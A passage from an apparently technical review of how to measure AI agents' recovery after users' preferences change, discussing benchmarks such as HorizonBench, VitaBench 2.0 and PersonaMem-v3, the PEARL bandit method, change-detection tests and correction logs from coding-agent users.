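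### One sentence that states the change

Li and colleagues then tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. They first gave the models the full history, then only the conversations that contained the old preference, the life event or the new preference. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old |
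|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Cutting the history from a median of 117,000 tokens to 5,300 did not help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so length and failed retrieval do not explain these errors. Stating the change added 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon, which suggests that both had trouble inferring it.

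In a further control on 195 of these questions, Li and colleagues replaced the added sentence with one about clearing out an email inbox. GPT-6 Astra's score barely changed, but Gemini's rose by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 9.2), so some of Gemini's gain may have nothing to do with the information about the preference. GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the answer, so inference is only one of its difficulties.

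When these newer models make errors, they seem more likely than the older ones to choose replies that fit the old preference. With the full history, such replies made up 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini's. But the shares were similar when the user stated the change, at 48% and 55%, so some of these replies may appeal to the models regardless of the history. A tester could check this by measuring how often models choose the same replies without seeing the history.

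Agents make additional errors when they have to retrieve evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it received ten messages chosen by word matching instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size (22.1%). Word matching can miss these conversations because, for example, a message about a fire shares few words with a question about how to offer encouragement.

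### Whether the new preference follows from the event

A benchmark of silent changes is fair only if someone could infer the new preference. Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, and asked which of five preferences the user now had. The majority chose the intended answer for 52 of 60 questions (86.7%), compared with 20% by chance. They chose it for 83.3% of the questions where the event was the only evidence of a change.

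The people had an easier task than the models because they saw the relevant event in isolation, and being asked about the user's preference afterwards hinted that it had changed. A model has to decide whether anything changed. In the simulation, a life event changes preferences only 15% of the time, a rate Li and colleagues based on a survey of people, so an assistant that kept an old preference after a typical event would usually be right.

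Some of the replies are also ambiguous. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read each reply on its own, they identified the intended preference about 82% of the time. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended preference, Gemini answered 76.2% correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 33.3% correctly when given the full history. Ambiguity may explain much of Gemini's error, but not most of GPT-6 Astra's.

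### How the filter lowers the scores

Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all answered it incorrectly without the full history, which reduced 45,006 candidates to 4,245. This filter removes questions that a model can answer by choosing the most natural reply. In many of the remaining questions, the most natural reply is wrong.

As a result, ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 scored 15.4% even on preferences that hadn't changed. When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter to require errors from three of the five models, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The headline 52.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often an assistant would satisfy real users. HorizonBench is better suited to comparing conditions, such as stated and unstated changes.

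The old-preference rate also depends on which model wrote the questions. It averaged 38.2% on questions from OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together wrote more than three-quarters of the benchmark. On the Claude and Gemini questions, the average model's errors were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences varies less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three sources.

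Multiple-choice tests may also hide errors caused by old preferences. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B another test of changed preferences in two formats, and its accuracy was nearly the same in both. The old preference accounted for 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers and 29.4% when it chose from a list. The models in HorizonBench might return to old preferences more often in conversation than their multiple-choice answers indicate.

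*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests 400 silent changes with three kinds of open-ended question. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The model might have to say whether the user still cycles, respond to a request for a maintenance plan that assumes daily rides, or suggest a commute for the week. The best model scored 55.2% across all three. Asking these questions separately can distinguish a model that misses the change from one that notices it but still recommends the bike.

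### Choosing controls for a recovery test

A tester can separate most of these causes with two extra runs. The first is a control conversation of the same length that states the final goal at the start and never changes it, which controls for task difficulty and conversation length. The second repeats the changing conversation but states the correct current goal before the agent acts. If the agent improves, it had trouble working out the goal. If it still does worse than in the control, the old messages or its earlier work may be interfering. If users normally provide information in pieces, it is worth adding a third run that reveals the goal gradually without revising it.

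Tests of agents with long-term memory also need a run without that memory. In *TEPA* (2026), an agent that added new notes without removing old ones succeeded 13.8% of the time after the user's preferences completely reversed, compared with 83.7% without memory.

Testers should also record in advance what the agent would do under the old goal, so they can label stale errors directly. They should compare the rate of these errors with how often the agent takes the same actions when it was never given the old goal, because it may choose them for other reasons. In the hotel example, booking a room at €190 is weaker evidence of a stale error if the agent also books such rooms for users who never had a €200 budget.

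None of these studies measures recovery time. IntentFlux requests an answer right after the final edit, Tack and colleagues grade only the last message, and HorizonBench scores one choice per question. An agent that would have recovered one turn later therefore scores the same as one that would never have recovered.

HorizonBench provides limited evidence that models recover more often when the user later expresses the new preference. When the models saw only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2% of questions correctly if the life event was the only evidence of the change, and 35.2% if the user had also expressed the new preference later. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 51.4% and 65.9%. But the two conditions used different questions, and the older models often did worse when the history mentioned the new preference more often than the old one.

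To measure how quickly an agent recovers, a tester could copy the conversation at several points after the change, ask for an answer at each, and run the same controls. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 60% right after the change to 25% ten turns later, while the no-change control stays at 20%. The excess over the control has fallen from 40 percentage points to 5, so the agent has almost recovered, even though it still fails a quarter of its tasks.

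## Forgetting preferences that are still valid

An agent can avoid every stale error by deleting all it knows about the user, but it would then fail to respect the preferences the user still has. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated teacher who orders fruit tea with half the sugar and no ice. In April, the teacher asks for watermelon tea in future because no other flavor still tastes refreshing. The right order the next day is watermelon tea, still with half the sugar and no ice. An agent that orders mango tea has missed the update, while one that orders watermelon tea with ice has lost a preference that was still valid.

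### How continual learning measures forgetting

In continual learning, researchers train a model on one task after another and check whether it gets worse at the earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested the model on every task after each stage of training. If $R_{j,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after training stage $j$, then after $T$ stages

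$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big).$$

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score right after the model learned it. It is negative if the model forgot, and positive if later training helped. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compared the final score with the best the model had ever achieved:

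$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j<T}R_{j,i}-R_{T,i}\Big).$$

Suppose a model learns three tasks and gets these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80% | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 90% | 85% | – |
| After stage 3 | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The model's average accuracy is 80%, its backward transfer is −7.5 points and its forgetting is 12.5 points. Backward transfer and forgetting differ because the model improved on task 1 during stage 2 before getting worse.

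All three measures use only the scores at the end of each stage. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested models throughout training and found that scores on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then recovered. They called this temporary drop the stability gap. An agent could have a similar gap while it revises its notes, so testers should check retention at several points after a change.

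### Why these measures mislead after a goal change

In most continual-learning tests, the right answers to the old tasks never change: a photograph of a bird still shows a bird after the model has learned to recognize cars. But if a user changes three of ten preferences, a perfect agent will stop acting on the three old ones. Grading against the original answers would give that agent a forgetting score of 30%, and would give a score of 0% to an agent that ignored every change.

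Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, stored facts about simulated users in small sets of extra weights attached to the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They then asked the model about some facts that were still valid, which it should recall, and others that had expired, for which it should answer "Unknown". With PCGrad, a training method that reduces interference between tasks, the model recalled 82% of valid facts but gave the right answer for 0% of expired ones. A system designed to let facts expire recalled 68% of valid facts and gave the right answer for 59% of expired ones. A test that penalized all forgetting would have favored PCGrad.

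### Scoring updating and retention separately

A tester can replace these measures with two scores. Retention is the share of unchanged preferences that the agent still follows, and updating is the share of changed preferences that it now follows.

Suppose a user has ten preferences and changes three. Agent X updates all three but loses two of the other seven. Agent Y updates only one of the three but keeps all seven unchanged ones.

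| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Retention | 5 of 7 (71%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Preferences followed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The agents have the same total, but X has to edit its memory more carefully and Y has to detect more changes. The total also depends on how many preferences change. If the user had 100 preferences and changed three, and the agents kept the same updating and retention rates, X would follow about 72 and Y 98. When changes are rare, a single score therefore favors an agent that seldom updates.

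Retention should include only the preferences that the agent followed before the change, since it can't forget a preference it never learned. Some losses would have happened without the change. Suppose agent X followed seven still-valid preferences before the change and lost two of them afterward. If X loses one of the seven in a control run with no change, the change probably accounts for only one of the two losses.

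The tester also has to decide which preferences are still valid. If a user becomes vegetarian, an agent should stop suggesting the user's favorite steakhouse, so the tester shouldn't count this as a lost preference.

A deleted preference needs different treatment from a replaced one. When the teacher in VitaBench stops liking sushi, the agent should stop choosing sushi because the teacher likes it, but it doesn't have to avoid sushi. The tester can check this by comparing the agent's choices with those of an agent that never knew about the old preference.

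### What an overall task score combines

VitaBench 2.0 provides the data needed for both scores. Chen and colleagues wrote more than 2,000 preferences for 56 users, along with a history of which preferences each user added, deleted or modified between tasks. The agents must infer these preferences from conversations and records of orders, searches and reviews, then use simulated services to order food, buy from local businesses or book travel.

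The main results, however, combine updating, retention and ordinary task performance. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 50.3% of tasks on average when it had the user's whole history in context. Its average fell to 45.4% when the agent kept its own notes and to 43.0% when software retrieved old records by similarity. The lower scores could come from missed updates, lost preferences or both.

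When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct current preferences, the Claude models still passed an average of only 51.2% of tasks and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Most failures in a test like this may therefore have nothing to do with remembering what the user wants. A tester would need this condition as a reference to measure updating and retention fairly.

### Changes that did not happen

An agent can also make a false update, inferring a change in preference that never happened. One of VitaBench's users likes strong coffee in the morning but weaker coffee in the afternoon. After seeing three afternoon orders, an agent might conclude that the user has given up strong coffee and bring the wrong drink the next morning.

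Testers can measure false updates by adding decoys, events that resemble a preference change but are not one, such as an order for a guest or a joke about going vegan. The false-update rate is the share of decoys after which the agent abandons a valid preference. A benchmark without decoys favors agents that update on every hint, even though many events, including most of those in HorizonBench, leave preferences unchanged.

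Waiting for more evidence reduces false updates but slows recovery. Suppose a user orders something other than their usual drink 10% of the time, at random. These are the expected errors in 100 orders if the user's lasting preference never changes:

| When the agent switches | Errors in 100 orders |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| After two exceptions in a row | About 12 |
| After every exception | 18 |

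The agent that switches after every exception often makes two errors, one on the exception and another when the user returns to the usual drink. Waiting for two exceptions before switching avoids about six errors in 100 orders but adds about one error after each real change. Waiting is therefore better unless the user's lasting preference changes more than about six times in 100 orders.

*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory system that waits for several possible signs of change before it revises a stored preference. When a message fits a familiar topic but mentions new things or conditions, the system sets it aside as possible evidence of a change. Once it has collected a set number of these messages, a language model compares them with the stored facts and decides whether the user's preference has changed. If so, the system records the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date.

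With Qwen3.5-27B, the system answered 69.3% of questions correctly on the shorter version of PersonaMem, a benchmark of changing preferences, compared with 64.4% for the next best system. But it scored 62% on questions about how preferences had evolved, compared with 65% for Mem0, a commercial system that stores short facts. These scores don't measure how many false updates the system prevented by waiting, because a wrong answer could come from a false update, a missed update or a failed search.

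### Interests that fade

Some preferences change without any statement or obvious event. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, which appeared in August, built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymized records of social media activity over 30 days. They tracked 1,554 interests, each belonging to one user, and sorted them by how they developed:

| Pattern | Share | What the agent should usually do |
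|---|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps coming back | 77% | Keep the preference |
| Diminishing: activity fades | 13% | Give it less weight |
| Emerging: activity grows | 8% | Start using it |
| Bursty: a short spike | 1% | Let it expire |

An agent that updated too readily would therefore risk forgetting a large majority of interests. But these shares don't show how often individual people's interests change, because each simulated user was drawn from the records of about ten people with similar interests, which were pooled to protect privacy. Users may also have become less active on a subject because the feed stopped showing posts about it, rather than because they lost interest.

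One of the benchmark's tests checks whether an agent still relies on a short-term interest after it has expired, for example by bringing up a cruise the user is no longer planning. A second test ranks recommendations before and after the interest expires, so an agent also has to use the interest while it is valid. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on the two tests, from the paper's main chart:

| How GPT-5.5 used the history | Not relying on expired interests | Ranking before and after expiry |
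|---|---|---|
| Kept its own notes | 79.7 | 46.2 |
| Had the whole history in context | 73.1 | 56.4 |
| Searched files with Codex, a coding agent | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Retrieved facts with Mem0 | 56.9 | 57.7 |

On the first test, GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases with its own notes and 51.4% with Mem0. On the second test, it did better with Mem0 than with its notes. The tests have different formats and scoring methods, so their results can't be compared exactly. But an agent that forgot about the cruise immediately would have an outdated-answer rate of zero, so a low rate is meaningful only if the agent also used the interest while it lasted.

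Jiang and colleagues also tracked individual entries in the notes. About 14% of lines disappeared or changed wording at each update. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 63.2% of the facts remained in some form at the end. This rose to 83.1% with 4,096 tokens and 90.8% with 8,192. Some of the missing facts had probably expired, so these survival rates are not retention scores, which would count only the facts that were still valid.

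### Information with different lifespans

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's benchmark, published in November 2026, classifies facts about users by how long they last and whether they change. They used Gemini 3.7 Flash to generate 909 histories of simulated users, each lasting 700 to 1,500 days, and recorded when each fact was valid. Stable facts, such as a user's profession, last from 90 days to ten years. Transient facts, such as today's lunch, last at most ten days. Contested facts, such as the user's current project, change over time. The benchmark also includes routines and one-time facts that last a few weeks.

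Their system stores each fact in two of 32 columns of weights, and each column fades at its own rate. After $\Delta t$ days, column $b_i$ becomes

$$b_i\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_i}.$$

A small controller decides whether to store each fact, how strongly, and which lifespan $\tau_i$ to give its columns. After 100 days, a column with a $\tau_i$ of 25 days keeps about 2% of its strength, while one with a $\tau_i$ of 20,000 days keeps 99.5%.

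This table gives accuracy for 15 new users. An answer counts as correct if it accurately recalls a valid fact or is "Unknown" for an expired one. The margins of error are about five to seven points.

| Method | Stable | Contested | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything strongly, with no controller | 65% | 51% | 11% |
| Controller, with storage locations learned | 40% | 56% | 44% |
| Controller, with ideal storage locations | 39% | 57% | 59% |
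| Rules that use the true lifespans | 56% | 51% | 77% |

The controller was much better at letting transient facts expire, but the system also lost many stable facts. With ideal storage locations, it recalled only 33% of stable facts while they were still valid, mainly because facts shared columns. When a short-lived fact was stored in a column that held part of a stable one, it reset the column's lifespan, so the system could lose the user's profession along with what they had for lunch that day.

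Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then gave stable facts 32 columns of their own. Recall of valid stable facts rose from 33% to 70%, but the share of correct "Unknown" answers about expired stable facts fell from 81% to 67%. The extra columns also doubled the storage for each user, from 11 to 22 megabytes.

Agents that keep written notes can have the same problem without sharing any weights. If an agent replaces the single note "mango tea, half sugar, no ice" with "watermelon tea", it also loses the user's preferences about sugar and ice. Storing each preference separately would make this less likely.

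### How PEARL limits forgetting

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to limit forgetting to the preferences that an agent's errors call into question. The system chooses one of several replies for a user and receives the user's rating of only that reply. A small neural network predicts the ratings.

Suppose a user who wanted short, formal replies now wants long, formal ones. The system should start testing different lengths but remain confident about formality. PEARL works as follows:

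1. For each possible reply $k$, the network predicts a rating $\mu_k$ and represents the user and the reply together as 128 numbers, $g_k$.
2. The system calculates its uncertainty about the reply, $\sigma_k = \sqrt{g_k^{\top}A^{-1}g_k}$. The matrix $A^{-1}$ gives the uncertainty in each direction of those 128 numbers, and uncertainty is low in directions with many past ratings.
3. The system shows the reply with the highest value of $\mu_k + \gamma\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k$, where $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of its recent prediction errors for this user and $\gamma$ is a constant. It therefore tries uncertain replies mainly when its predictions for the user have been poor.
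4. After the user gives a rating $r$, the system lowers its uncertainty in direction $g_k$, as a standard method would.
5. If the error is larger than $\varepsilon_u$, and $\varepsilon_u$ is above 0.05, the system adds uncertainty back in the same direction:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\mu_k)^2\,g_k g_k^{\top}.$$

6. The system updates $\varepsilon_u$, giving 70% of the weight to the latest error. From time to time, it retrains the network on recent ratings and recalculates $A^{-1}$.

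Here $\eta$ sets how much uncertainty the system restores, and a cap keeps uncertainty from exceeding its original level. Step 5 is new because standard methods of this kind only reduce uncertainty between retrainings, so they can stay confident in a prediction that is no longer true.

As a simplified example, suppose length and formality are separate directions, each with an entry of 0.0100 in $A^{-1}$. A reply that differs only in length gets a rating 0.6 away from the prediction. With $\eta$ = 0.01, step 4 lowers the entry for length to 0.0099 and step 5 raises it to 0.0135. The entry for formality stays at 0.0100.

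Discounting, an older method, raises uncertainty in all directions by the same proportion. At 1% per step, raising the entry for length by 35% would take about 30 steps, and the entry for formality would also rise by 35%. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy show that if only $s$ of $d$ directions change, discounting adds about $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty as a method that affects only the changed directions, assuming that uncertainty was similar in all directions. With five of 128 directions changed, that is about 25 times as much. A sliding window, like the one Garivier and Moulines studied, drops old ratings even if they are still informative.

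The advantage depends on whether the ratings separate one preference from another. If a reply is both short and formal, a low rating doesn't show which quality the user disliked, so step 5 adds uncertainty about both. To separate them, the system needs ratings of replies that combine length and formality in different ways.

False alarms also do relatively little harm in PEARL. If $\varepsilon_u$ is 0.10 and one unusual rating produces an error of 0.6, $\varepsilon_u$ rises to 0.45. After two more ratings with errors of 0.1, it falls back to 0.13. A rating given in a bad mood therefore makes the system experiment briefly, whereas an agent that rewrote its notes in response could keep the false preference for months.

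### Results on real ratings

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 cases in which a person had rated four replies and clearly preferred some to others. After initial training, they reversed some users' ratings, so that those users' favorite replies became their lowest rated. The table shows the average rating, from 0 to 1, of the chosen replies after ten passes through the data. The greedy system always chooses the reply with the highest predicted rating.

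| Share of users reversed | PEARL | PEARL without step 5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

In the test with half the users reversed, which produced the paper's headline results, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than the greedy system (counting 0.01 as a point) and 2.5 points higher than the best competing neural bandit, a system that uses a neural network to choose while learning from its own choices. That competitor is PEARL without step 5, so the 2.5 points measure what restoring uncertainty adds. The gain was only 0.2 points when a quarter of users changed, and the same when three-quarters changed gradually.

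With preferences reversed for half the users, discounting scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on its strength. Sliding windows scored 0.544 to 0.560, barely above random choice (0.542). But even the longest window covered only 1,000 ratings, fewer than one per user on average. The windows may have scored poorly because they were too short for this dataset, rather than because forgetting everything equally is always so harmful.

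The trigger in step 5 seems to matter less than the direction. A version that restored uncertainty after every rating, even when the error was small, scored 0.637, only 0.4 points below PEARL. In PEARL, the trigger fired in about 40% of interactions.

PEARL's advantage also took time to appear. After one pass through the data with half the users reversed, it scored 0.544, compared with 0.547 without step 5 and 0.541 for the greedy system. With a quarter of users reversed, the greedy system was 1.3 points ahead after the first pass. Real users would not rate the same replies ten times, so the final scores are weak evidence of how many errors they would see early in a transition.

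### Whether the experiment included a partial change

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate PEARL with a user who changes one preference and keeps others, but their main experiment does not test this. It reverses all of the ratings for some users and leaves the other users unchanged. Reversing a user's ratings reverses every preference they reflect, so someone who liked short, accurate replies would now prefer long, inaccurate ones.

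A separate simulation reversed all five preferences of all ten users. PEARL scored 0.848, compared with 0.795 for a standard neural bandit and 0.711 for the greedy system. No old preference was worth keeping, so PEARL's advantage must have come from something other than retaining old preferences, probably from trying more alternatives after large errors.

The closest evidence about individual preferences comes from a survey in which PRISM's participants rated how important eight qualities were. After the reversal, prediction errors were somewhat larger for users who cared more about helpfulness (a correlation of 0.18) or factual accuracy (0.13), but not for those who cared more about creativity. This suggests that some stated preferences influenced the ratings more than others. It doesn't show that PEARL can update one preference while keeping another, because the reversal affected every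 preference.

The results do allow a rough comparison of updating and retention between users. When half the users changed, the average shortfall from the best available reply was:

| | Greedy | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Users who changed | 0.355 | 0.227 |
| Users who did not change | 0.190 | 0.240 |

PEARL did 12.8 points better than the greedy system for users whose preferences changed and 5.0 points worse for those whose preferences did not. The average gain is 3.9 points, which matches the headline result apart from rounding. Elsewhere, the paper describes a gain of about five points for users who changed and similar performance for the others, which would average only about 2.5 points. If the figures in the table are right, the headline result includes a substantial loss for users whose preferences were still valid.

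Every user's preferences are known in the simulation, so a direct test would need only a small change to it. The experimenters could reverse two of each user's five preferences, then score PEARL separately on choices that depend on the reversed preferences and choices that depend on the other three. To measure false updates, they could also run the simulation with no reversals but an occasional misleading rating. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy themselves call for a benchmark that distinguishes partial changes from complete ones.

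## Measuring recovery with real users

In deployment, nobody records the day a user stops wanting coffee, and the user may not know the date either. Testers also don't know the right action, so they can't be sure which of the agent's actions were errors. Li and colleagues generated HorizonBench's conversations artificially because a real user's history can fit several different sequences of preferences.

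### Feedback that arrives only when the agent acts

Users mostly react to what an agent does. They can reject a poor suggestion, but if the agent stays silent, it does not find out whether they needed help. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that decide when to offer help, calls this selective feedback.

Selective feedback can make an agent appear to recover when it has only become less active. Suppose an assistant places 20 orders a week, and after the user's tastes change, 30% of them are wrong, so it receives six complaints a week. If it then becomes cautious and places only five orders a week at the same error rate, complaints fall to one or two. The agent has learned nothing about the new tastes, and the user now does most of the ordering.

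Long-term evidence from real users is also scarce. Tang, Cao and colleagues classified 13 representative benchmarks and studies of proactive agents. Only two reported outcomes for people, and neither followed individuals over a long period.

### How often people's preferences change

For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences on subjects such as food, daily rhythms and risk. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

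An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is the distance from "strongly like" to neutral. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share depends heavily on the size of change required:

| Minimum move in two to five ratings | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
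| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these moves may be unrelated to the event, since people don't always give the same rating twice. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for unrelated reasons, independently of the others, about 18% of events would meet the standard anyway. With a 5% chance, about 3% would. Participants whose events were cancelled or postponed could serve as a comparison group, but the estimate excludes those events.

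The estimate relies on self-ratings of planned events, so it does not cover sudden ones such as an illness or the loss of a job. Participants also chose preferences they already expected the events to affect. People may change their ratings without changing their behavior. For example, someone may rate healthy food higher after a holiday but keep ordering the same lunch. The surveys were two weeks apart, so a change could have happened on any of about 14 days. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training, so the rate may differ for other users.

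### Detecting a change from corrections

If users don't report that their goals have changed, a tester can look for a lasting rise in how often users correct the agent. The Page–Hinkley test is a standard way to detect such a rise. For example, *NOMAD* (Colaco, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) uses the test to help a system that classifies data streams adjust when the data shift.

Let $x_t$ be 1 if the user corrects the agent on task $t$ and 0 otherwise. The test adds up how far corrections exceed their average so far, $\bar{x}_t$, minus a small allowance $\delta$ for ordinary variation:

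$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta\big).$$

It raises an alarm when $m_t$ has risen by a threshold $h$ above its lowest value so far. If the tester already knows the usual correction rate $p_0$, the test reduces to a version of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - p_0 - \delta\big), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h.$$

Suppose a user normally corrects 10% of tasks, and the tester sets $\delta$ to 0.1. Each correction then adds 0.8 to the total, and each task without one subtracts 0.2, though the total can't fall below zero. In the first ten tasks, the user makes one correction, at task 4. The total rises to 0.8 and is back at zero by task 8. The user's preference changes after task 10, and the next seven tasks go as follows:

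| Task | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Total $S_t$ | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

With a threshold of 1.6, the alarm comes at task 13, three tasks after the change. With 2.4, it comes at task 16. A threshold of 0.8 would have given a false alarm at task 4. If the change raises the correction rate to 60%, the long-run averages are:

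| Threshold | Tasks until a false alarm, if nothing changes | Tasks until detection after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1.6 | 81 | 4.1 |
| 2.4 | 348 | 6.2 |

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Whether the middle setting is acceptable depends on how often preferences change. If they change once in 100 tasks, it produces slightly more false alarms than true ones. It is also slow to detect partial changes, taking about 22 tasks on average when a change affects so few tasks that the correction rate rises only to 20%. Running a separate test for each kind of preference would help, but each test would then have fewer corrections to work with.

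### Why detection delay affects recovery time

An agent that waits for an alarm before revising its notes keeps making stale errors until the alarm comes, so its recovery time is the detection delay plus the time it needs to learn the new preference. With the middle threshold, an agent that needs two further tasks to learn would take about six tasks to recover, and faster learning could save at most two of them. An agent that acts on a clear statement of the new preference avoids the detection delay.

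A tester who uses the alarm to date the change makes the opposite error. In the example, measuring from task 13 would leave out the first three tasks after the change and make recovery look faster than it was. The tester can reduce this error by measuring from the last task at which the total was zero, which here is task 11, one task after the change.

Relying on alarms also leaves out the best recoveries, as does starting the clock at the first error. If the total starts at zero, an agent that makes one error after a change and then adapts raises it only to 0.8, too low to trigger an alarm set at 1.6. Some alarms will have causes other than a goal change, such as a run of harder tasks.

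### What corrections and interruptions can show

Most public data on corrections by real users comes from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the September 2026 data, Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished. Pushback includes supplying missing information, rejecting the work and reporting that it is broken.

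Most of this feedback probably doesn't follow a goal change. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by the user's behavior. Users changed the goal partway through in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. A rise in corrections is therefore weak evidence of a goal change unless someone reads what the users said.

A fall in corrections is not proof of recovery either. Suppose an agent gets 30 of every 100 tasks wrong and never improves, but the user grows tired of complaining:

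| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 tasks | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of errors the user corrects | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Corrections per 100 tasks | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The corrections fall by three-quarters, as a tester would hope if the agent were recovering. Real logs also leave it unclear whether fewer corrections mean that the agent has recovered. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Only 9.33% of these episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions required the developer to correct the agent explicitly. In the other episodes, the developer may have fixed the problem by hand, accepted it or given up. The study excludes silent rejections and direct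 edits because chat logs do not capture them.

Interruptions depend on how closely a user is watching. As the first section described, experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones. Anthropic found that they also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. It suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to stepping in when necessary, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become worse. Some interruptions also aren't complaints. In Anthropic's sample, 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves.

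Interventions can become less frequent as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Measuring success separately makes the fall in interventions easier to interpret.

### Undone work and abandoned tasks

Undone actions reveal some errors that users don't mention. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' saved versions, and developers deleted most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in any form, so most deletions discarded the agent's work. But a developer may discard code because it was wrong, the goal changed, or it was only an experiment. The survival rate was higher, at 65.0%, when agents wrote nearly all the code, which could reflect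 better work or less careful checking.

The same measure shows the risk of comparing logs over time. Between the April and September releases of SWE-chat, code survival rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The number of projects also rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, but some of the rise could come from changes in who used them and for what.

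Abandoned tasks are a natural sign of failure, but the logs may not include them. SWE-chat, for example, includes a session only if the developer saves some work from it. Its sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the true total and were scored zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. In a study of recovery, the missing sessions could include many in which the agent never adapted to the user's new goal.

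Repeated surveys can reach people who have stopped correcting the agent, though not those who drop out of the study. Respondents also forget when a change happened. A question about coffee may prompt them to tell the agent that they've switched to tea, and the agent then recovers sooner than it would have without the survey.

### How well simulated users match people

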